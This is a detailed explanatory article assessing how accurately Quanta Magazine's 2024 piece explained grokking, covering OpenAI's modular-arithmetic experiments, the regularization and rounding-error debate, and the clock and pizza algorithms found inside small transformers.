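# Quanta Magazine's 2024 article on "grokking" in neural networks, and how accurately the press explained it

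## What the Quanta article reported

Grokking is a delayed improvement that researchers sometimes see when training a neural network. The network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time. Then, well after most engineers would have stopped training, it becomes highly accurate on the new ones too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022. On 12 April 2024, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy explained it to general readers in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, which also covered two years of follow-up work on what such networks compute.

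Ananthaswamy's book on the mathematics of machine learning, *Why Machines Learn*, came out three months later. In an interview about it, he told Ethan Siegel that much of machine learning is about avoiding overfitting, in which a program learns chance patterns in its training examples and then makes errors on anything else. Grokking is odd because the network overfits at first but later learns to handle new examples correctly.

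### The task and the network

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, engineers show it examples, measure its error with a number called the loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Each adjustment is one optimization step. The network learns from examples called the training data, and engineers check it on examples they held back, called the test data. A network generalizes if it answers the test data correctly. It overfits if it fits the training data well but does badly on the test data.

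Addition on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, makes a small example. Sums that pass 4 wrap round to 0, so 3 + 4 = 2. The whole table has twenty-five cells, and here five of them are missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

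The twenty visible cells are the training data and the five question marks are the test data. A network that has only memorized the visible cells scores 100% on them but can only guess the rest, while one that has found the rule fills in all five correctly. Mathematicians call the rule modular addition, here "modulo 5". An ordinary clock works modulo 12, and Ananthaswamy's example is 11 + 2 = 1.

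Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, worked with tables of this kind modulo 97, so a full addition table had 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. They trained the network on a random fraction of the cells and tested it on the rest, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. They also used tables for subtraction, division, several polynomials, and combining reorderings of five objects. The network was a small transformer, the design that language models use, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), excluding those that encode the symbols. The most powerful models of the time had up to a trillion parameters, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*.

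The network received each equation as a string of five symbols: a number, the operation, a second number, an equals sign and the answer. Only errors in the answer counted. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the symbol for 12 did not show that 12 is one more than 11 or that it is written as a 1 followed by a 2. The network could learn how the numbers were related only from how they combined in the visible cells.

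For most runs, the researchers used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, and stopped after 100,000 steps. For the division run that opens their paper, they turned off weight decay and allowed a million steps to show how late the change can come.

Ananthaswamy writes in Quanta that after grokking, the network "could suddenly ace any test data", a phrase that a reader could easily take too broadly. For addition, the test data are the cells of one table held back from training, some thousands of sums at most. The network cannot add 100 and 5, because it has no symbol for 100.

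### The article's claims

Without the storytelling, the article comes to nine claims that later evidence can test. They follow here in Ananthaswamy's order.

1. The discovery was an accident. A member of the OpenAI team forgot to stop a training run, and the network, now far past the point of overfitting, turned out to have learned the task.

2. The change was sudden. Loss on the training data had come close to zero while loss on the test data climbed, and then accuracy on the test data shot up to 100%. The team tried other tasks and other networks, and the effect held up.

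3. The network had arranged the numbers in a circle. Inside a network each number is a point in a space of many dimensions, and when the researchers flattened that space to two dimensions the points formed a ring, though nobody had told the network what "modulo" meant. (In the plot that Power and colleagues published, the line round the ring joins each number to the one eight further on, so it does not run 0, 1, 2 like a clock face.)

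4. Networks that grok modular addition can do it in at least two ways, both built on sines and cosines. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, took apart a simpler network and found the clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then found networks that use the pizza algorithm, which works from a line midway between two points on the circle.

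5. When the MIT team trained many networks, about 40% of the algorithms they found were varieties of clock or pizza. The team could not decipher the others.

6. Grokking survives wrong answers in the training data. A team at the University of Maryland planted random errors there. The network first memorized everything, errors included, but once it had grokked it gave correct answers even for the entries where the training data were wrong.

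7. Memorizing and generalizing compete inside the network. On Nanda's account the network hits on memorizing first because that is easier, although it is costly, since every single example takes up capacity. Meanwhile parts of the network begin to form the general solution. The jump in accuracy comes at the end of this gradual process, when the general solution is in place and the memorized answers are gone.

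8. The general solution wins if training includes regularization, which Ananthaswamy describes as a process that reduces the complexity of the function the model can learn. He does not mention weight decay, the form of it that Power and colleagues mostly used.

9. The research is in its infancy. Researchers had studied only extremely small networks, and it was unclear whether the findings would hold in bigger ones. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" beside everything that neural networks now do.

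Most of this comes from people who did the work. Besides Belkin, Ananthaswamy quotes Nanda, Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud of MIT, and Darshil Doshi, who co-wrote the Maryland paper. Belkin, the outside voice, calls the original result exciting but also raises the sharpest reservation, that a complete account of how one network does one sum may do little to explain why networks in general come to generalize. The OpenAI team is represented only by Alethea Power, the first author of its paper, whose words Ananthaswamy took from a talk.

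In the seventh and eighth claims, Ananthaswamy calls the memorizing algorithm "simpler" when he explains why it comes first, then says a paragraph later that the generalizing algorithm wins because it is "less complex". Both can be true, since an algorithm can be simple in the sense that it is easy to find or in the sense that it takes little to maintain. Nanda's wording, that generalization is simpler "for the same [level of] performance", suggests the second sense. But readers new to the subject have to work out this distinction for themselves.

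Ananthaswamy writes that generalization wins if the network has regularization. Many readers will take this to mean "only if", which is a much stronger claim and seems doubtful, since the training run shown at the start of the OpenAI paper used no weight decay.

### The forgotten training run

Power told the story in a September 2022 talk, and Ananthaswamy repeats the line that the team "got lucky", where lucky meant forgetful. He calls the occasion a conference, but Girl Geek X (2022), which published the video with a transcript, lists it as one of several lightning talks at a dinner for some 120 guests at OpenAI's San Francisco office, where the company was also recruiting for its residency programme. The talk, titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again", was about perseverance and compared the network's long failure to Power's own slow route into the field. Power said that a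 coworker started an experiment, went on vacation, forgot to stop it, and came back a week later to a network that had learned. Ananthaswamy leaves out how long the coworker was away and adds that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team, which Power did not mention in the talk.

Five weeks before Quanta's article, MIT Technology Review published a different version of the story. In it, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of Power's co-authors, accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours, returned to find that they had worked, and then teamed up with colleagues to study the effect. This version doesn't mention a vacation, and two people make the mistake instead of one. Sandrine Ceurstemont's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, reports only that the team accidentally left a model training for much longer.

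The accounts fit together reasonably well if Burda or Edwards was the coworker on vacation, but that is a guess, and none of them confirms it. The anecdote still circulates without a name. Welch Labs' video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) has a chapter headed "An Accidental Discovery at OpenAI", and a viewer who heard the vacation story in the video tried to find out who had made the discovery. In the forum thread *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?*, this viewer complained that the discoverer had been treated shabbily, and was referred to the paper, which has five authors and does not mention a vacation.

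The January 2022 paper does not mention an accident. Power and colleagues describe training runs of planned length, each repeated from several random starting points. Scientists often leave lucky breaks out of their papers, so the omission hardly counts against the story, which a member of the team told in public. But a sentence near the top of Quanta's article is inaccurate in saying that OpenAI's researchers reported in January 2022 what happened to networks that "accidentally" trained for too long. The runs reported that month were deliberate, and the story of the accident comes from a talk Power gave eight months later. The error matters little scientifically because, as Power told the audience, the team recreated the effect many times and with two independently written versions of the code.

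### The borrowed word

Robert A. Heinlein invented "grok" for his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It is a Martian verb that literally means "to drink", and it also means to understand something so completely that one merges with it. Ananthaswamy quotes the definition in which "the observer becomes a part of the process being observed".

Power and colleagues gave the word a more technical meaning. In their list of findings, it describes how test accuracy sometimes begins to rise suddenly from chance towards perfection, long after severe overfitting. Researchers can see this on a graph without deciding whether a network understands arithmetic. But the paper's abstract also uses the older sense when it describes networks "grokking" a pattern in the data. Power embraced that sense in the talk, telling the dinner guests that Heinlein's definition describes exactly what these networks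 do and that the network had worked so long that "it became the knowledge it was trying to get".

Quanta's article follows the talk more than the paper here. Ananthaswamy hedges when he writes that the network "seemed to develop an understanding", but he states outright that it had "grokked and become the solution".

Stephen Downes, who writes about teaching and learning, took the second literally. In a short notice of the article, downes.ca's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), he compared grokking to knowledge a person cannot help having, such as recognizing one's mother at a train station. He then paraphrased the article as meaning that the network's internal structure "becomes the phenomenon it is attempting to learn", with its understanding of modular arithmetic "physically arranged into a circle". He added the word "physically", and it is wrong. The circle is a pattern in how the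 weights for different numbers relate to one another, and it becomes visible when someone plots them. The computer stores those weights as ordinary lists of values, not in a physical circle. Still, Downes had read the article attentively and said that he was paraphrasing, and the sentence about a network that had "become the solution" strongly encouraged that reading.

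## What the training experiments show about late generalization

Quanta Magazine's claim that the network improved suddenly comes from the first graph in the OpenAI paper. For that graph, Power and colleagues trained their small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, about 4,650 examples. Accuracy on these examples was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. By then the network had been through its training examples roughly 110,000 times.

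The rise in test accuracy took some 900,000 steps, or nine-tenths of the whole run. It looks sudden because the graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the climb would fill nine-tenths of the width. The delay is still real, since by step 100,000 the network had trained for over a hundred times as long as it needed to fit its examples. Quanta is also right that loss on the test data rose in the meantime. It increased from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell.

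The word "suddenly" describes some later experiments better. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Its test loss stayed high for about 9,400 steps and then dropped over the next 4,600. The drop looks sharp on any axis, though it still took thousands of updates.

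### When the delay appears

Late generalization appears only under fairly particular conditions, which Quanta's article leaves out. A reader could therefore conclude that any network will eventually generalize if training continues long enough past the point of overfitting.

Power and colleagues found that a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing was typical when the network had barely enough data to generalize. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. When the network was trained on 25–30% of the table that combines reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Removing five points at that rate would make the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples did not grow, so the whole increase was extra delay.

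Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern in addition modulo 113. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized immediately, those trained on 30–50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalized after 40,000 steps. The team could not produce grokking in addition modulo 401. Networks trained on 5% or 10% of the table only memorized, and those trained on 20% generalized immediately.

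On some tables, OpenAI's network memorized the training data but did not generalize. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the table in the training data. Those runs stopped at 100,000 steps, so the network might have generalized with more training. Generalization also required the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to be within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

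Whether a network groks modular addition depends partly on how the numbers are encoded. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, replaced the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input, with random strings of 14 binary digits. This made the examples harder to memorize, and the delay in generalization disappeared.

The broadest survey of such conditions is *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), which Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google published eight months before Quanta's article. They trained over a thousand small networks, nine for each combination of settings, on a simpler task than modular addition. Given thirty 1s and 0s, a network had to decide whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. They called grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that goes away unless network size, weight decay,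 amount of data and other settings are just right. With too little weight decay, the networks memorized answers and never generalized. With somewhat more they generalized late, with more still they generalized straight away, and with too much they learned nothing. Pearce and colleagues also found networks that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing, and some that later switched back.

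### The dispute over regularization

Quanta's statement that generalization wins with regularization is too strong if it means that this always happens. Pearce and colleagues report that the simplest version of their modular addition network did not generalize even with weight decay, and that they had to split one of its weight matrices into two to make it generalize. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking when they used a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, another standard form of regularization.

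Researchers disagree about the "only if" reading, on which regularization is necessary. Nanda's networks needed it. Without weight decay, they memorized their examples and showed no sign of forming the general solution, although dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay in some runs. But OpenAI's million-step run used no weight decay. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, the University of Maryland team (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) stressed that their networks could generalize without explicit regularization, contrary to what they called the common belief. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) list eight papers that found weight decay unnecessary and three that found it necessary. Neither list includes Nanda's paper, so the tally is only a rough guide.

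Much of the conflict seems to come from how the networks measure error and how computers round numbers. Most of these studies use cross-entropy loss. The network gives each possible answer a score, and the loss depends on the lead, m, of the right answer's score over all the others combined:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

A network that already gets every training example right can still lower this loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor. This increases m without changing the network's answers. Prieto and colleagues found that these updates dominate training once the network has fitted its examples.

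When m reaches about 16.6, e^(−m) is about 0.00000006, which is so small that adding it to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. The computer then records a loss of zero, and the correction that would have raised the right answer's score disappears. Once this has happened for a large share of the examples, the network stops improving.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by training a small network, without regularization, on 40% of the addition table modulo 113. With the standard loss, its test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, the network grokked, still without regularization. They got the same result with transformers. Under this explanation, weight decay often seems necessary because it keeps the scores small, so rounding does not end the learning early. Nanda's team had used 64-bit numbers, which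 only delay the problem, so the explanation may well apply to their networks too.

This also helps explain the Maryland result. Doshi and colleagues mostly used squared error, which sets a fixed target for every score and penalizes overshooting, so a network can't keep lowering its loss by inflating its scores. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking or Glitching?* that many demonstrations of grokking without regularization used this loss.

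OpenAI's run is harder to explain. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more data can start to generalize before rounding stops them, so training on half the table helped. But something else was probably involved too. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division task with weight decay set to zero. Long after the network had fitted its examples, they saw a cycle in which the last layer's weights grew quickly, the training loss spiked, and the growth levelled off. Test accuracy tended to jump at these "slingshots". Without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost only alongside them. Both disappeared when the team raised a small constant in Adam, the standard method for computing the updates. At the highest value they tried, the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

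Thilak and colleagues thought the slingshots were a useful quirk of Adam. Liu and colleagues traced them to the same rounding error that Prieto's team had studied. When they computed just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, the spikes went away. In their explanation, rounding removes the correction for the right answer but leaves the tiny corrections for the wrong ones, so the weights slowly drift. Eventually the right answer's lead on some example falls back below the threshold, and its correction returns at full size. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the corrections, which is close to zero by then, so the network takes a step typically about fifty times larger than the one before. In modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, so accuracy rose in stages, which is another reason to be careful with the word "suddenly".

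It does not follow that slingshots are good for generalization. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss calculation so that the rounding error no longer occurs, and the spikes vanished. They then compared the two versions:

| Task and setting | Test accuracy, standard loss | Test accuracy, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 31, with weight decay | 94% on average | 100% |
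| a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay | 61%, then 23% after one spike | 85% |

In both cases the spikes did harm. Barron and colleagues offer a different explanation for networks like those of Thilak and colleagues. These networks rescale their internal signals just before the output, so larger weights leave the answers unchanged but make every later update smaller relative to the weights. Each spike enlarges the weights, which acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. If that is right, the network behind OpenAI's best-known curve probably had a kind of unplanned regularization. This is an inference from the later reruns, but it fits both the missing weight decay and the very long delay before generalization.

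The dispute illustrates what small controlled experiments are good for. The researchers know every cell of the table, so they can measure generalization exactly, and they can change one setting and run everything again. One clear counterexample refutes a claim that grokking *always* needs weight decay. A failure to grok is much weaker evidence, because it may result from the loss function, the number format or when the run ended. Experiments on modular tables also can't show how often grokking occurs elsewhere, or whether it has the same cause there. Barron and colleagues note that leads as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

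Quanta's article appeared before Prieto's, Liu's and Barron's teams published their work on rounding errors. But OpenAI's run without weight decay, the slingshot paper and the Maryland paper were already available, and the article discusses the Maryland paper.

### Why the network generalizes late

Quanta explains the delay with Nanda's idea that memorizing and generalizing compete, which is one of many explanations. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe eleven proposed mechanisms, several of which overlap.

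One explanation that has fared badly is that the network wanders at random among the solutions that fit the training data until it happens on one that generalizes. If that were true, some starting weights should shorten the wait, and if many copies are run at once, one should generalize early. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Boaz Barak's team looked for both effects on a task much like Google's 1s and 0s and found neither.

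A second proposal is that networks that start with large weights quickly find a solution that memorizes, and weight decay then reduces the overall size of the weights to a range where solutions tend to generalize. This explains much of what weight decay does, but grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without regularization while the weights grew substantially, and another researcher saw grokking even when training pushed the weights to grow.

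Other researchers divide training into two regimes. At first the weights stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits its examples using random features. It builds features suited to the task only later. Under certain conditions, the time spent in the first regime is proportional to log(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the weight decay would halve that time. With no weight decay the formula gives an infinite time, so it cannot fully explain networks that grok without any. Bertolotti and Cazzola find little evidence against the general idea of two regimes, but add that it offers limited insight into what drives generalization after the first one ends.

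The rounding research has its own answer, and it comes with a direct test. If a network that has fitted its examples spends most of each update inflating its scores, little is left for learning anything new. Prieto and colleagues removed that part of every update, and on addition modulo 113 the network generalized quickly, with no initial period of overfitting. Making the delay vanish on demand is stronger evidence than watching some quantity change at the moment of grokking, which is what several of the other proposals rely on. (Bertolotti and Cazzola credit this work to a different group, whose paper has a very similar title.)

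Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that no single mechanism fully explains grokking and that several may act at different stages of training. Quanta's explanation is plausible, but general readers could not tell from it that there were others.

### Memorized errors that survive

Quanta also says that grokking comes only when the network has "completely removed the memorizing algorithm". The Maryland experiment tests this well, because the researchers planted wrong answers that a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. Doshi and colleagues showed a two-layer network half of the addition table modulo 97 and replaced the answers in 35% of those examples with random ones, which makes about 1,650 corrupted entries. They then varied the weight decay:

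| Weight decay | Corrupted training entries | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network repeats nearly all the planted errors | Nearly all correct |
| 5 | Network repeats some errors and corrects the rest | Nearly all correct |
| 15 | Network corrects nearly all of them | Nearly all correct |
| 20 | Network ends up guessing | Correct at first, then guessing |

Without regularization, the network learned the rule and answered unseen sums correctly, but it still repeated the wrong answers planted in its training data. With enough regularization, the network went through two stages, according to Doshi and colleagues. It first reached high accuracy on both the test data and the training data, including the planted errors. It then unlearned what it had memorized, and its accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to about 65% because it now gave the true answer where the training data had a false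 one.

Quanta's paragraph on this study reports only that the network came to correct the planted errors, and does not mention that this usually took regularization. Without it, networks with plenty of training data corrected only some of the errors. The omission matters because the uncorrected errors contradict what the article says a few paragraphs later about complete removal.

That statement describes some networks. In Nanda's network, the test loss fell while weight decay was removing the memorized answers, and in Google's 1s-and-0s task, the jump came as the last weights attached to irrelevant digits disappeared. But the statement is wrong as a general condition for grokking. Doshi and colleagues studied an unregularized network that had learned both the rule and the errors, and ranked its neurons by how regularly their weights rose and fell from one number to the next. When they deleted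 the least regular neurons first, the network lost the memorized errors but its test accuracy stayed high. When they deleted the most regular neurons first, it lost the rule and kept the errors.

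## What was found inside the trained networks

The weights in the Maryland network rise and fall in a regular pattern, as the coordinates of numbers placed around a circle do. A point's horizontal position on a circle is a cosine and its vertical position is a sine, so both rise and fall in waves as the point moves around the circle. Most of Quanta Magazine's description of the inside of these networks concerns such circles and how the networks use them.

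The article credits the first circle to the OpenAI team, which is fair, but the team described it more cautiously. Power and colleagues reported clear structure in only some of their networks. They plotted the weights of the output layer, so the points on their ring represent possible answers, not "the numbers a and b" as Ananthaswamy writes. Their plotting method keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the ring is suggestive at best. They did not work out how a network could use the ring to add.

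### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that a smaller network uses. The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7, which equals 1, illustrates it. The numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, separated by an angle w of 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees.

1. The network looks up where each number stands, as a cosine and a sine. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97).

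2. It combines the two positions into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 3 and 5, this gives (0.62, 0.78). Their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1.

3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is lower for every other c. Here 1 scores 1.00, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

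The second step is the hard one for a network because it requires multiplying one input by another, and most of a network only adds weighted inputs. Nanda's team traced part of the multiplication to attention, the transformer component that moves information between input positions and can multiply as it does so.

One circle works well for seven numbers but poorly for 113, because the answers next to the right one on the circle score almost as well as it does. The network therefore combines several circles, each with its own frequency k, which is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 on the circle with k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well on both circles but badly on a third with k = 52.

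Frequency also explains the steps of eight in OpenAI's ring. On a circle modulo 97 with k = 12, adding eight to a number means turning through 96/97 of a circle, which ends right beside the starting point. The ring looks like one of Nanda's circles, though Power and colleagues did not have this explanation at the time.

Quanta describes all this as the network performing "discrete Fourier transforms" on the numbers, as does the paper's abstract. That phrase makes the first step sound harder than it is, since the network looks up sines and cosines in a table it has learned. The researchers were the ones who ran Fourier transforms, on the network's weights, to find out which waves the weights contained.

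### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues broke down their network's table of number positions into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The team also checked the network's outputs, because a pattern in the weights might be a by-product. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with its own adjustable strength, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell.

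The most convincing test was to delete parts of the network's output. Deleting the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance. Deleting everything else slightly improved performance, cutting an already tiny loss by 70%. Both results should have been different if the network computed its answers some other way and the waves played no part.

Ananthaswamy carefully says that this was at least what Nanda's "particular network" was doing, but the paper supports a somewhat broader claim. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same procedure with three or four key frequencies each, although the frequencies differed.

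### Gradual under the surface

Once the team knew which frequencies mattered, it could go back through saved copies of the network and ask when they had begun to matter. It used two measures. One is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, which shows how good the general solution is by itself. The other is the loss on the training data when the researchers take out just those frequencies, which shows how well the network can do by memory alone. (An epoch, one pass through the training data, is a single optimization step here.)

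| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, and the key frequencies played no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The general solution improved and the network relied less on memory, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss dropped |

The middle phase is the evidence for Nanda's remark in Quanta that sudden things can be "gradual under the surface". The usual graphs would have shown no change for 8,000 epochs, while the network moved steadily from one way of answering to another. The four other networks went through the same phases. All of them had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times.

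So the claim is well supported for this task, but the article doesn't mention that both measures need the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They could show afterwards that progress had been gradual, but they say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They switched off the part of the transformer that Nanda's team had credited with multiplying and substituted a fixed form of attention that weights both inputs equally. The network still learned modular addition, this time modulo 59, so it must have worked without the multiplication in step 2.

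The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the point midway between the two numbers. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, their average, but the correct answer is 1. To get from the average to the sum, the algorithm divides the circle into fourteen slices, twice as many as there are numbers, and labels them 0 to 6 and then 0 to 6 again. Each slice is 25.7 degrees wide, so the direction of 4, at 205.7 degrees, is eight slices round from the start, and that slice is labelled 1.

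The doubling is needed because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 6, which also add to 1, is directly across the centre from that of 3 and 5. All the midpoints for one sum fall on one line through the centre, and the two slices at the ends of that line have the same label.

Quanta's description omits the double set of labels. In its version, the reader numbers the slices in order, draws arrows to the two numbers being added, bisects the angle between them and reads off the slice on that line. With seven slices, this gives 4 for 3 + 5. Followed literally, the method works only when the answer is 0. The geometry is right, and a clause about the labels would have corrected the description.

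A network can do the relabelling with little computation. Reading a slice from the double set of labels means doubling the midpoint's angle t, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary neurons pass on positive signals and block negative ones, so they can compute absolute values more easily than they can multiply two inputs.

### "Theoretically just as accurate"

Ananthaswamy writes that the pizza operations are "theoretically just as accurate as the clock approach". The scores show how far that holds. Where the clock gives a candidate the score cos(w(a+b−c)), the pizza gives it

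|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which has nothing to do with their sum. Modulo 7, with one circle, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 3 + 5 or 2 + 6 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Pizza, 3 + 5 | 0.39 | **0.62** | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
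| Pizza, 2 + 6 | 0.14 | **0.22** | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The right answer scores highest in every row, but for 2 and 6, which are nearly opposite each other, it leads by only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for the clock method. Modulo 59, the factor can drop below 0.03, so a little noise is enough to change the answer. With an even number of hours, the factor can be exactly zero. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza method cannot distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10.

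Zhong and colleagues measured this weakness. When they kept only one circle of their pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed on pairs a particular distance apart. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A footnote gives 99.7% for what appear to be the same three circles, and the paper does not explain the difference. Their comparison network, which had normal attention, scored 100% with three circles. The full pizza network also scored 100%, using three additional circles on which the pairs that had been nearly opposite are close together.

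The phrase in Quanta is therefore true of whole networks and, in theory, of a single circle with an odd number of hours. It is also true of the recipe Ananthaswamy gives, once the labels are corrected, because even two opposite arrows have a bisecting line. But the network averages the two points, and the average of two opposite points has no direction. The article omits this, the one respect in which the pizza algorithm is clearly worse.

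### The 40% figure

Quanta's figure of 40% for clock and pizza together does not appear in the revised version of the MIT team's paper. In that version, 34.31% of the one-layer networks were "circular", and the share was much lower in deeper ones: 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Liu may have given Ananthaswamy the 40% in their interview, perhaps as a rough figure for one-layer networks, but the article gives no source for it.

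"Circular" describes how a network arranges the numbers, so it doesn't mean quite the same as "clock or pizza". Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if the four main directions in which the number positions vary matched pure waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. A network that adds using slightly untidy circles would fail. Most of the circular networks behaved like a clock or a pizza, and some that were not circular also showed features of a pizza. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left those for later study.

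Any such percentage also depends on which networks the researchers chose to train. Zhong's team added a setting that ranges from fixed attention to normal attention and chose its value at random for each run. In some experiments they also varied the network's width. Networks with low values mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with high values mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. The figure therefore describes one set of experiments and shouldn't be read as the chance that a network will learn something people can understand.

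The article also calls these "grokking neural networks", which is doubtful. The MIT team trained on 80% of all pairs to speed up training, and Nanda's networks had shown no delay with that much data. The modulus and other settings were different, so the comparison is not conclusive, but many of the networks behind the 40% figure probably never grokked in the sense of improving late.

### Who did the work

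Quanta says that Nanda "designed an even simpler version" of OpenAI's network. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Tom Lieberum built the minimal one-layer version and was the first to notice the surprising regularity inside it. Nanda then analyzed the weights, identified the algorithm and found the three phases, so the article is right about the main discovery. It does not name Lieberum, or Lawrence Chan and Jess Smith, who tested whether the results held for other networks.

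The article names only Ziming Liu in connection with the pizza algorithm, and a photo caption says that he "discovered a second way" in which these networks process data. The paper's first author is Ziqian Zhong, and Zhong and Liu contributed equally, according to a note on its first page. Ananthaswamy does write "Liu and colleagues", and a magazine cannot list everyone, but omitting the first author's name makes the paper harder for readers to find.

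### One algorithm or two

Since the article appeared, a group based mainly at McGill University in Montreal has questioned in two papers whether clock and pizza are separate algorithms. One paper's claims are much bolder than the other's.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, they argue, each frequency in a network picks out a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The method doesn't need exact remainders, so it also works for prime numbers such as 113.

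This explains why a few frequencies are enough. The team proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and then found logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. It also found that networks trained modulo 66, which has useful divisors, tended to use frequencies that gave exact remainders.

Agreement is easy to find at this level of generality, though. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the proof that neurons pick out such groups applies to any neuron whose response is a wave. They also allow that clock and pizza circuits can be very different ways of carrying out the same scheme. Neither point contradicts Zhong's team.

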